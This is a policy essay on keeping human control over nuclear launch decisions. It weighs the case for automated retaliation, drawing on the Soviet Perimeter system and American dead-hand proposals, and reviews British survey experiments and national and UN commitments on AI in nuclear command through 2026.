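A state that doubts it could retaliate after a nuclear attack may be willing to keep human control only if its rivals do, as in an assurance game. It may even prefer to give up that control whatever its rivals do, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Depp and Scharre read the Soviet Perimeter system and Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, as signs that Moscow will accept risks that American officials would not.

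Rivals can also have different payoffs. Suppose one nuclear-armed state would automate regardless of what the others did. A rival with harmony payoffs would still leave the decision to people, but one with assurance payoffs would automate in response. So a promise helps most among states that would restrain themselves if they trusted the others, and it can fail if the state most tempted to automate doesn't join.

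On the battlefield, speed wins fights, and the incentives look much more like the prisoner's dilemma. A drone that can choose its own target keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link, and a defence against a swarm may need to react faster than any operator could. The Center for AI Policy concluded that a country with such weapons has no incentive to forgo them. Mistakes also do less damage. A drone that hits the wrong vehicle may kill innocent people, but it does not destroy the state that sent it, so a general might accept an error rate that would be unthinkable in a nuclear launch.

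Advocates who want to regulate these weapons often ask for measures other than restraint, such as safety testing. Simmons-Edler and colleagues reject a fixed requirement for human control of every lower-level decision and propose common testing standards instead. A voluntary group of states would keep the standards up to date, and each government would test its own weapons. The Center for AI Policy also thinks norms on safety testing are possible, because no military wants a weapon that attacks its own side. This gives each government its own reason to test, although one in a hurry might still cut testing short.

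This comparison supports starting with nuclear weapons, since states agree most easily when none of them gains by cheating. But it also weakens the hope that other limits will follow. When states promise to do what they would have done anyway, they give no evidence that they could restrain themselves when they would gain by cheating.

### What followed three earlier agreements

Advocates can reply that a first agreement changes what governments are willing to try next. Scharre and Lamberth call arms control "path-dependent", meaning that new limits often build on old ones. They think the Cold War treaties probably had a snowballing effect, though agreements from 1963, 1967 and 1995 give that claim mixed support.

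The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The negotiators had made their task easier by leaving out underground tests, which would have required the on-site inspections that worried the Kremlin. They then needed only 12 days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Within the next decade, the superpowers accepted limits on nuclear weapons in space and on the seabed, on missile defences and on the number of missile launchers. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also credits the 1963 treaty with laying the groundwork for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which covers underground tests too.

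But that took until 1996, and in 1999 the US Senate voted against ratifying it. EBSCO's *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty* records that testing meanwhile moved underground and increased. Some of those tests still vented radioactive gas across borders, according to papers published by the National Security Archive (2013). The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, judged that the Limited Test Ban Treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive.

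The treaty may even have slowed progress toward a ban on all testing. Before 1963, fallout had frightened the public, in part because a survey of baby teeth found more radioactive strontium in children born after large-scale testing began. Once tests moved underground, there was far less fallout and probably less pressure to stop testing altogether.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned weapons of mass destruction in space and military use of the moon. The Soviet Union at first tried to tie it to disarmament of short- and medium-range missiles. The treaty resembles the launch rule more than the test ban does, because it required states to give up something they had little use for. Scharre and Lamberth found that bans on taking weapons into new places succeeded only where the line was clear and the military value was low.

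The Seabed Treaty came four years later and banned weapons of mass destruction from the ocean floor beyond a 12-mile coastal zone. No treaty against anti-satellite weapons followed. The United States and the Soviet Union each demonstrated such weapons and cancelled their programmes in the 1980s without a formal agreement. Several countries have carried out destructive tests, and in 2022 the United States unilaterally promised to stop conducting one kind of these tests.

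In 1995 states banned lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. They gave up little, because armies may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily. Lamberth and Scharre judged in 2023 that the ban had held, partly because it defines the banned weapons by their purpose. New technology is less likely to make such a rule obsolete than a limit on laser power. A rule requiring human control over nuclear launches has the same strength, since it governs who decides, regardless of how the machine works.

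But the laser ban seems to have led to very little. Scharre and Lamberth credit the 2008 ban on cluster munitions to the campaign against landmines and trace no later treaty to the ban on lasers. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN convention that includes the laser ban. In 2025, Simmons-Edler and colleagues wrote that efforts at the UN and elsewhere even to define AI-powered autonomous weapons had struggled to produce useful standards.

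It is also hard to know how much the 1963 treaty contributed to the agreements that followed. The Cuban missile crisis of the previous year had given both superpowers reason to want agreements, and they might have reached some without a test ban. Arms control was also simpler with only two great powers. Several of the later treaties have since collapsed, partly because Washington and Moscow began to worry about other countries' missiles.

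When one limit did help produce another, the two usually covered similar weapons. Old prohibitions on poison prepared the way for bans on chemical and biological weapons, the ban on landmines for the ban on cluster munitions, and one nuclear treaty for the next. If that pattern holds, a rule on launch decisions would lead most naturally to another nuclear rule. One candidate, from Depp and Scharre, is a commitment not to put nuclear weapons on drones that can go out on patrol and return. Operators might send out such a drone before anyone had decided to strike, then lose contact with it. In 2017 a small US Army drone flew more than 600 miles, from southern Arizona to Denver, after its operators lost communications. The three treaties give much less reason to expect a launch rule to lead to limits on ordinary armed drones.

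### Is the step easy because it is empty?

If no government wants a machine to decide on nuclear war, a promise not to build one may achieve nothing. This is true, at least today, of states with harmony payoffs, meaning states that would prefer to keep the decision in human hands whatever other states did.

The best reply is that payoffs can change. AI may make submarines easier to find, and a government that now trusts its second strike might then doubt it. If its payoffs became those of an assurance game, it would keep human control only if it thought its rivals were likely enough to do the same, and an established promise could sustain that belief. Such a promise is far easier to obtain before any government is tempted to give up human control. Governments also cannot be certain of their rivals' payoffs, so they may learn something even from a statement that is easy to make.

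Depp and Scharre think an official policy carries more weight than the remarks of individual generals, because it also makes clear to people within the military that they must keep humans in charge. They would like to see the policy written into law, which a later administration could not change without Congress. In the 1980s, when the United States was developing the missile defences known as Star Wars, Congress required an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" for strategic missile defence. In April 2023, a bipartisan group of representatives introduced a bill to do something similar for nuclear launches.

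This reply works only if the promise survives the change in incentives it is meant to guard against. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restrained American missile defences for 30 years, until Washington decided it needed protection from North Korea and Iran and withdrew. A promise that was easy to make is also weak evidence of what a state will do when keeping it becomes difficult. The test ban at least made its signatories pay for underground tests. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, told ChinaTalk that he would not even call the US-Chinese statement an agreement, though he counted it a win that both governments published the same sentence. That seems a fair assessment. The statement is worth having, mainly as insurance, but it is poor evidence that harder limits are achievable.

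### The weapons AI is already changing

Another objection is that diplomats are working on a danger that hardly exists yet while AI changes war in other ways. Of the 26 systems that Simmons-Edler and colleagues list, militaries had already deployed 14 by 2024, and none of the 26 is meant to make nuclear launch decisions. Scharre and Depp likewise told War on the Rocks in 2026 that AI in nuclear operations was "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was focusing its AI work on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The Pentagon had recently used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran.

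These uses could themselves lead to nuclear war. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) warns that autonomous weapons and AI decision-support systems create new ways for conflicts to escalate to nuclear use, and that the main efforts to reduce the risks of military AI do not adequately address them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine an autonomous patrol on a tense border that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. If both neighbours had nuclear weapons, the fighting could escalate until one leader had to decide whether to launch them. That decision would comply with the rule, because a person would make it, even though a machine had started the crisis.

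So a launch rule cannot be the only limit, but the evidence does not show that work on it has taken attention away from the others. Attention is scarce, and Vaddi recalled that people who work on nuclear weapons tended to ask why they should take on AI as well, when they already had delayed modernisation programmes and hostile rivals to deal with. But the American promise took up only one sentence of the 2022 review, and by November 2023, a year before the US-Chinese statement, more than 40 countries had joined the United States in endorsing a declaration on the responsible military use of AI.

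The aftermath of the test ban suggests a more serious risk, that a limited success reduces the pressure for a larger one. A government could answer questions about its drones by pointing to its nuclear promise. The obvious precaution is to pursue an agreement on uncrewed ships at the same time. That agreement would rely mostly on naval officers rather than nuclear negotiators, and rivals could see whether each side complied. It would also address one way a machine's mistake could bring two nuclear-armed states into conflict.

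## The case for automating retaliation

Nuclear deterrence works when an enemy expects devastating retaliation for an attack. If only people can order retaliation, someone with that authority must survive the attack, learn of it and still be able to reach the forces. An enemy who could kill the leaders or cut their communications, which strategists call decapitation, might hope to escape retaliation even if many of the victim's missiles survived. A few strategists conclude that strict human control can invite an attack, and that a system certain to retaliate would remove the reason for one. The American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that the United States may need such a system. “Dead Hand” is the nickname of Perimeter, the Soviet system built to ensure retaliation.

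The argument has a simple arithmetic. Let *s* be the chance that the leaders survive a first strike and order retaliation, and *m* the chance that an automated system retaliates if they do not. The attacker then faces retaliation with probability

*s* + (1 − *s*)*m*

As an invented example, if *s* is 40% and *m* is 90%, the system raises the chance of retaliation from 40% to 94%. An attacker might risk a 40% chance of retaliation but would be very unlikely to risk a 94% chance. If *s* is already 98%, the same system raises the chance only to 99.8%, which would change few attackers' minds.

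Horowitz and colleagues expect the temptation to automate to vary between states. A government that fears losing its forces or command system may accept a risk of accidents that a more secure one would avoid, and may automate early warning, targeting or launch. The evidence for this prediction is thin. Their main example of a state that went far towards automation is the Soviet Union. They also describe heavy Chinese investment in AI to help troops recognise a disarming attack sooner, but this would support warning and decisions, not automate launch.

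### How Perimeter worked

According to an interview in Daily Kos (2009), Soviet leaders began to fear an attack that would kill the country's leadership in the late 1970s, as NATO prepared to put Pershing II missiles in Europe. Colonel Valery Yarynich had the job of perfecting a troubled, partly automatic system that would launch Soviet missiles if the Kremlin's leaders were dead. West Hawaii Today (2012) reports that the system went on combat duty in 1985.

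Blair (1993), in *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons*, reconstructed the system from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it, and American officials confirmed key details. Together with later accounts, his gives this sequence:

1. In a crisis, the General Staff, the highest Soviet military body, switches the system on. It sends a radio station near Moscow part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
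2. Sensors watch for the light, radiation, ground shock and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they detect one, the system checks whether its links to the General Staff still work.
4. If the links are dead, authority to launch passes to whoever is on duty in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
5. Command rockets take off and fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting the launch order and the codes. The missiles below can then fire without any action by their own crews.

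The Soviet military tested the last step on 13 November 1984. It fired a command rocket, which relayed a launch order to an intercontinental missile in Kazakhstan, and that missile then flew to a test range in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked the two launches, 40 minutes apart, and saw nothing remarkable.

Accounts disagree about how the system's delay of 15 minutes to an hour works. HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System* quotes a passage in which the delay applies when the communication links still work. If that time passes with no further sign of attack, the system shuts down on the assumption that someone is still alive to give orders. Horowitz and colleagues describe the delay as time for the General Staff to order the system to halt before authority passes to the bunker.

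The accounts disagree more seriously about the people in the bunker. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, mentions three officers who were to launch the command rockets. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation wrote of a single man with a launch button. In both versions a person could presumably refuse. In Blair's version, people have much less to do. A small team carries out "certain mechanical procedures", and the apparatus itself forms and transmits the launch order.

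If the officers did have a choice, Perimeter kept a human in the loop and would have satisfied a narrow rule that a person must make the launch decision. It is less clear how free that choice would have been. In a Wired article, the journalist Nicholas Thompson (2009) imagined a soldier alone underground with a checklist, surrounded by evidence that everyone he knew was dead. Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do in that position, and Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

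Some former Soviet officials said the military had studied or even developed a dead hand but never put it into service. Horowitz and colleagues think these officials may have meant a fully automatic version. Other officials confirmed that Perimeter was active but did not make clear how much of it was automatic.

Its present state is even harder to establish. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was spending lavishly to modernise it and kept it on constant combat alert. In ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action*, Thompson said in 2009 that it was still in place but on lower alert. Lowther and McGiffin cite an interview in which Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, said it worked and had been improved. Outsiders cannot check any of this, and a Russian general has a reason to say that retaliation is certain.

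### A system to restrain its owners

The Soviet Union never told the United States about Perimeter, and a secret system seems useless as a deterrent. The president's adviser in *Dr. Strangelove* makes the same point about the film's doomsday machine. When Thompson described Perimeter to James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, Woolsey said he hoped to God the Soviets had been more sensible than that.

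The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) summarises Thompson's three explanations: Soviet officials were secretive by habit, they worried that the Americans would find a way to disable the system, and they had built it partly "to deter themselves". Yarynich and another Soviet source, Zheleznyakov, told Thompson that the system was meant to stop an overeager leader from launching too early in a crisis. According to WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, which quotes the article, Zheleznyakov said the point was "to cool down all these hotheads".

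The best argument for automated retaliation may be that it makes a leader less likely to launch on a false alarm, which is also the danger that the case for human control addresses. A leader who sees a warning of attack and expects to be dead in ten minutes has a strong reason to fire at once. If he knows that retaliation will follow even without him, he can wait and find out whether the warning is real. A false alarm like those of 1979, 1980 and 1983 then does no harm, because Perimeter needs an actual nuclear explosion before it can act. The argument holds even if the system is secret, since only its owners have to know about it.

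The claim is plausible, but it comes from men who worked on the system, and nobody has shown that a Soviet leader ever waited because the system existed. It also depends on the leader trusting a system that nobody could test in a real nuclear war.

### The American proposal

Lowther and McGiffin start from what they call attack-time compression. Soviet bombers once took hours to reach the United States, and missiles cut that to half an hour or less. They argue that newer Russian and Chinese weapons will leave even less time, especially stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons. Hypersonic weapons travel at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre. They quote a RAND engineer who estimated that a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch.

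They describe three conventional ways to respond and find drawbacks in all of them. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, such as missiles moved by road and rail, but it would have to accept many American deaths before it retaliated. It could watch for signs that a rival was preparing an attack and strike first, which they call antithetical to American values. Or it could put weapons close to its rivals, so that those rivals had as little time to respond as Americans did and might agree to negotiate.

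Their fourth option was a command system based on AI. The president would decide in advance how to answer each kind of attack. The system would detect an attack, select the response he had approved for it and direct the forces to carry it out. They acknowledged that AI is "no panacea", that its failures are numerous and that it cannot learn nuclear war by repetition as a program learns the board game Go. They said their main concern was the shrinking time to respond to an attack, whichever remedy Washington chose.

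*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks about five years later, gave more detail. Soon after taking office, a president would study a range of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up the warning and remind the president which response he had preferred. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the closest scenario and authorise the response on its own. The president could switch to automatic in a crisis and tell the adversary that he had done so. Several algorithms of different design would have to agree on each assessment, and a person would have to step in if they disagreed.

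One argument for automating retaliation is that American presidents do not take part in nuclear command exercises, so a president would face the decision for the first time with minutes to make it. Choices he had made calmly beforehand, with advice and time to reconsider, might well be better. This weakens the objection that a programmed response comes from someone who knew too little, since a president deciding during an attack may not know much either. But manual mode, or exercises that included the president, would provide the same benefit without a machine that can launch weapons.

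Automatic mode could also turn a false alarm directly into a launch, because the American system would respond to its own assessment of incoming weapons. Perimeter was a possible safeguard against false alarms because it waited for a nuclear explosion and a break in communications. Agreement among several algorithms is little protection if they all use data from the same sensors. Handing disagreements to a person is sensible, but with six minutes to impact, that person would have too little time to decide, which is the problem the system was supposed to solve.

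### Threats that a person might not carry out

The other main argument for automation would apply even if every leader were sure to survive. It comes from Thomas Schelling, an economist whose books of 1960 and 1966 shaped the theory of nuclear bargaining. He started from the fact that carrying out a nuclear threat against a state that can retaliate is usually irrational. Once the enemy has done what the threat was meant to prevent, a launch cannot undo it and will probably lead to the destruction of the state that launches. An enemy who understands this may not believe the threat. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, doubted that the United States would trade New York for Paris.

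Leaders may also be unwilling to retaliate. At a Soviet exercise in 1972, officers briefed Leonid Brezhnev on an imagined American attack that killed 80 million Soviet citizens, then asked him to push a button. A general who was there said Brezhnev "trembled" and asked his defence minister whether it was definitely an exercise, according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009).

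One way to make a threat believable is to give up the ability to back down. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window, he can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Schelling's other solution was a "threat that leaves something to chance". Suppose two mountaineers are tied together, and one wants something from the other. If he threatened to jump, his partner would find it hard to believe, because both would die. But he can move closer to the edge, where either might slip, and his partner may give in before that happens.

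Even a small chance of nuclear attack can be enough to make a government back down. Suppose it values what it is defending at 1 and rates the harm from a nuclear attack at 100. It does better to back down whenever it thinks the chance of attack is above 1%. The state making the threat has to run the same risk, so the contest favours whichever side will tolerate more risk.

States have tried to create such risks by delegating launch authority, keeping missiles on high alert and making public threats that would be embarrassing to abandon. In each case, barring an accident, a person still has to decide to fire. Schwartz and Horowitz reason that an automated launch system goes further, because a computer would follow its program without weighing the consequences unless someone had programmed it to. They do not recommend building one, but they worry that a government might find the idea attractive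 and could use such a system to protect a conquest as well as to deter an attack.

### Testing the idea on British politicians and voters

They tested the idea with three survey experiments in Britain. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is obliged to help defend. Every respondent first read a version in which Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to attack Russian forces in Estonia with missiles or strike aircraft, but doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Respondents then read a version in which he explicitly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO uses either. In one form of this threat, Putin keeps control of the launch. In the other, he announces that AI will launch automatically when Russia's sensors detect the missiles or aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that this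 system is on.

The first study, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the public, about 400 for each explicit threat. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 participants and removed a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The third, in October 2024, had 117 participants, all Members of Parliament. It also left out that sentence, and each member saw both explicit threats in random order.

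In the first study, 35% of respondents thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the vague warning, compared with 56% when the threat was explicit. Support for using missiles and aircraft despite the warning fell from 54% to 45%. Explicit threats also made the public more willing to raise military spending and less willing to give up Britain's own nuclear weapons, so they would have drawbacks for the threatening state.

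The results were less consistent when Schwartz and Horowitz compared the automated threat with the one that Putin controlled:

| Effect of automating the threat | First public study | Second public study | Members of Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | 0.56 points higher, not significant |
| Willingness to cross the line | Lower (20% strongly opposed, against 10.9%) | Lower, but not significant | About 9 points fewer in favour |
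| Perceived chance of accidental use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | 1.61 points higher, not significant |

In theory, automation should make a threat more believable, and people should back down because they believe it. Only the first study found both effects. The public in the second study found the automated threat more believable but was not reliably more willing to give in. The politicians were more willing to give in to the automated threat but found it no more believable, putting the chance of nuclear use at about 39% whether or not the threat was automated.

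Schwartz and Horowitz offer two possible explanations, neither of which the experiment tested. The politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, since nobody can bargain with it, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to voters for backing down. The effect on their willingness to back down was modest, at 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, and came from only 117 people.

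### What a hypothetical threat can show

The two explicit threats differed in little besides who controlled the launch, so the experiments are good evidence that describing a threat as automated can change what people say they would do. This matters because sceptics might have expected people to dismiss such a threat as a bluff. The experiments are much weaker evidence about a real crisis. A politician answering a questionnaire has no allies calling, no classified briefings and no responsibility for the result. British respondents also already had views of Putin, and might have reacted differently to another leader.

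The scenario also removed the hardest practical problem by telling respondents as fact that the system existed and was switched on. A real government would have to prove this, and Horowitz and colleagues doubt that it could, because automation consists largely of software that an enemy cannot see at work before a crisis. They compare a state in this position to a driver who tears out the steering wheel but cannot throw it out of the window, so the other driver doesn't know that he can no longer swerve.

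An off switch creates a similar difficulty. A president who could return the system to manual control could stop a launch he knew to be a mistake, but the threat would be less believable because an enemy may expect him to use the switch. The second study's milder wording left open the possibility of an override, which may be why it had a weaker effect on willingness to cross the line, though chance could also explain the difference.

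The surveys tested a threat to protect an invasion, made while Russia's leader was alive and in control, not deterrence of a first strike on the leadership. Threatening nuclear use to protect an invasion is harder to make believable than threatening to retaliate for a nuclear attack on one's own country, so the results don't show how much a dead hand like Perimeter adds to deterrence. Also, a commitment wins a game of chicken only if the other driver can still swerve. If both sides automate their threats before either learns what the other has done, neither can swerve and they crash.

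### Other ways to keep retaliation certain

Critics of the American proposal reply mainly that the United States can already retaliate after any attack. Michael Horowitz told Field that a country with a secure second strike can probably cope with changes in the speed of an attack, "because you always have the ability to retaliate". O’Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet*, adds that the new Russian weapons change less than Lowther and McGiffin claim. Over a long distance, a hypersonic glider launched on a missile is slower than an ordinary ICBM, so it gives leaders more time. A nuclear torpedo could hit a port but would not reach Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast have been a real danger to Washington for decades.

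Submarines at sea keep the weapons safe, but they do not guarantee that anyone can order their use. O'Brien suggests dispersing leaders among fixed and mobile command posts, and restoring the ability of the president's aircraft to refuel in flight so that he could stay in the air longer. O'Brien also suggests that submarines could carry a letter of last resort, in which a head of government tells the captain what to do if the government no longer exists. Such a letter is a decision made in advance, like the responses in the American proposal, but a captain has to read it and act on it. He can also take days to confirm that his country has been destroyed, which makes a launch on a false alarm very unlikely.

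Another option is to let military commanders retaliate if they lose contact with the national leadership and see signs of nuclear explosions. Blair wrote that the United States had such arrangements from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, and called them an American version of the doomsday machine "with less technical gadgetry". This option keeps the launch decision with a person but gives more people the power to start a war. Blair wanted Washington to end such arrangements.

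Lowther and McGiffin object that a second strike comes only after the enemy has carried out a first. That is true, but automated retaliation would not stop missiles already in flight. It might destroy some that the enemy had held back. Otherwise, it would save American lives only by deterring the attack, which submarines can also do.

O'Brien also objects that the system's data would be unreliable. In Go, the positions of the pieces are never in doubt, but before a war an enemy would feed false information to American sensors, and once fighting began it would attack the satellites and communications networks the system relied on. A conventional war could thus cut some of the links whose loss an automated system might treat as a sign of nuclear attack. Engineers could make the system tolerate such losses, but O'Brien asks how it would then do the job its advocates intend any better than people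 would.

Perimeter's requirement of a nuclear explosion is a much better but incomplete safeguard. A terrorist bomb, an accident with a Soviet warhead or a single enemy strike could have met the requirement. If communications had failed at the same time, the officers in the bunker would have had to work out with almost no information whether they were in an all-out war.

### Which arsenals the replies protect least

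The choice comes down to a comparison of risks. Let *a* be the yearly chance that an enemy launches a disarming attack on a state without an automated system, and *b* the chance if it has one. Let *f* and *g* be the chances, without and with the system, that the state's own leader launches on a false alarm. Finally, let *e* be the chance that the system itself starts a war by mistake. If all these wars would be equally bad, the system makes nuclear war less likely only when

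(*a* − *b*) + (*f* − *g*) > *e*

Perimeter's builders could claim a benefit from both terms on the left. The second term offers much less support for the American proposal, because in automatic mode a false alarm that might once have misled the president could trigger the system instead.

To take the first term alone, suppose that the yearly chance of a disarming attack is 1 in 10,000 and that automation would halve it. The system would then be worth having only if it caused a mistaken war less than once in 20,000 years. If the chance of attack were 1 in 200, the break-even point would be one mistaken war in 400 years. These figures are invented, but no feasible test could show that a system would cause a mistaken war less than once in 20,000 years. The case for automation is therefore very weak for the United States, Britain and France, whose submarines give an attacker little hope of escaping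 retaliation.

The case for automating retaliation is stronger for a state with few weapons at known sites on land, no reliable submarines, and an enemy close by. India and Pakistan have very little warning of each other's missiles, though short flight times matter less to a government with well-hidden weapons. China was once nearer to this group because it doubted its early warning, but its large nuclear build-up has probably made a disarming strike harder. North Korea looks like the most obvious candidate because so much of its power rests with one man, but this is an inference from its general situation, not from evidence of how its launch system works.

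A ruler who fears a coup may also think it more dangerous to give submarine captains or regional commanders the power to launch than to rely on a machine. Horowitz and colleagues note that such a regime might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could control them.

But a state with a small arsenal and little money is also likely to have fewer satellites and radars to check a warning, so its automated system would probably make more mistakes. Those mistakes would also hurt its rivals, which gives them a reason to make decapitation seem less likely. Lowther and McGiffin say that after Washington learned of Perimeter, it used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not target the Soviet leadership directly. If so, Perimeter did eventually influence the United States, and the American response reduced the fear that had led the Soviet Union to build it.

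## What nuclear-armed states have promised

Five of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons: the United States, Britain, France, China and India. Russia, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea appear to have made no comparable declaration of their own. This is less certain than the votes and texts below, because an official from one of those four may have said something similar at a little-noticed meeting. No state has accepted a treaty obligation to keep such control, and the promises differ in how much of a launch they cover.

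### The decision alone, or the steps around it

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Peru on 16 November 2024, according to the White House statement quoted in *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2024). This narrow wording covers the launch decision, but not the warning and advice before it or the carrying out of the order afterwards. The presidents also called for prudence in developing military AI, but added nothing specific about nuclear forces.

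India took a similar position on 19 October 2026. Manish Tewari, a member of its parliament, told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", as News India Times (2026) reported. He also said AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions". In the same speech, India offered to turn its policy of never using nuclear weapons first into a multilateral legal commitment, but it seems to have made no such offer about human control.

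Britain and France promise more. Their policy is to keep "human control and involvement" in every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, repeats this wording in its preamble. "Informing" covers early warning, analysis and advice, and "executing" covers sending the order and firing the missiles. The promise applies only to "critical" actions, and each government can decide for itself which actions those are.

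The American nuclear policy review of 2022 used nearly the same words, and applied them to presidential decisions to end nuclear use as well as to start it. In October 2024 the Biden administration turned the policy into a rule for federal agencies. The rule forbids them to use AI to take a human out of the loop in actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to "initiate or terminate" nuclear use (Liang 2024, *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*). Agencies may ask for waivers from some other parts of the framework, but not from this one. Biden and Xi did not mention ending nuclear use in their joint statement. A machine that kept firing after the president ordered a halt would clearly break the American rule, but a lawyer could argue that it did not violate the joint statement, because a person had made the original decision to use the weapons.

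Resolution 80/23, which the General Assembly passed in December 2025, has the widest scope of all. It demands "human control and oversight" of all NC3 systems, critical or not, with or without AI. But "oversight" may require less of people at each step than the British and French "involvement" does, because an officer who is on the loop, able to stop a process but not needed to approve it, is still overseeing it.

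The Assembly partly closed that gap in its second paragraph, where it urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asks them to tell other states, voluntarily and without harming their own security, how they carry out those policies. It is slightly unclear which states this paragraph addresses, because under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), "nuclear-weapon State" means only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. If the Assembly used the term in that sense, the request to publish a policy does not apply to India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, though the demand for human control still does.

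A hypothetical case shows how far the wordings differ. Suppose that software combines satellite and radar data and reports an attack to the president, no officer reviews the report, and the president then decides what to do. This is consistent with the US-Chinese statement. It would break British, French and American policy, since a warning of attack is surely critical to informing the decision. Whether it complied with resolution 80/23 would depend on whether anyone was supervising the software.

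Lowther and McGiffin proposed an automatic mode in which a president chooses responses in advance and a machine later matches one to an attack and launches. The US and Chinese presidents did not specify when the human has to decide, so a state with such a system could claim to have kept their promise because a person had made the decision months earlier. Most people would call this an evasion. The American rule of October 2024 is much harder to evade in this way, because nobody would be in the loop when the machine carried out the president's earlier choice.

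### Summits, declarations and American law

Larger groups of states have been less consistent about nuclear weapons. In February 2023 the US State Department published a draft Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which included a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons close to the British and French formula. By November 2023, when other governments began to endorse the declaration, it no longer contained that sentence, so the more than 40 countries that had joined the United States by then made no promise about nuclear launches by endorsing it.

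In September 2024, 60 of the 100 countries at the Seoul summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) adopted a non-binding "blueprint for action", according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024). The blueprint included a pledge to "maintain human control and involvement" in actions concerning nuclear use. China did not sign. The hosts had not invited Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine.

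Earlier that summer, the White House had disclosed that China refused to commit to keeping nuclear decisions under human control. But two months after the Seoul summit, Xi agreed to the joint statement with Biden. China may have disliked the blueprint's wider wording, the forum, or both. Its change of position is a reason to be cautious about inferring a state's views from its refusal to sign a particular document.

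Support at the REAIM summits has since shrunk. At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries endorsed the closing document. Neither the United States nor China endorsed it.

The US Congress has also taken up the subject. A bipartisan bill introduced in April 2023 would have barred federal money for any system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but it did not become law. The annual defence act that Biden signed in December 2024 includes a milder provision with no penalty attached. It declares as US policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. The provision is still more durable than the October 2024 executive framework, which a president can replace without asking Congress.

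| Date | Who made the promise | What people are to control | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States, in its nuclear policy review | Actions critical to informing and executing a decision to start or end nuclear use | National policy |
| 2022 | United States, Britain and France | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Joint political statement |
| November 2023 | United States and more than 40 others | Nothing specific to nuclear weapons, after the loss of a sentence in the February draft | Political declaration |
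| September 2024 | 60 countries at the Seoul summit | Actions concerning nuclear use | Non-binding |
| October 2024 | United States, in its AI framework | Actions critical to informing and executing a decision to start or end nuclear use | Binds federal agencies while in force |
| November 2024 | United States and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Joint political statement |
| December 2024 | US Congress and president | The carrying out of the president's decision | Statement of policy in a statute |
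| December 2025 | UN General Assembly, resolution 80/23 | NC3 as a whole | Recommendation |
| October 2026 | India | The decision to use nuclear weapons | National statement |

Promises that bind more states generally cover less. The strictest rule in the table applies only to one government's own agencies, and the sentence that two rivals could both accept is about as short as such a promise can be. Resolution 80/23 combines a very wide demand with the support of 118 states, but none of them has nuclear weapons.

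### How the nuclear-armed states voted

Mexico proposed the resolution, and the other original sponsors were Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. It went first to the First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament. NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025) reported on 1 November that the committee had adopted it. The vote was 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States.

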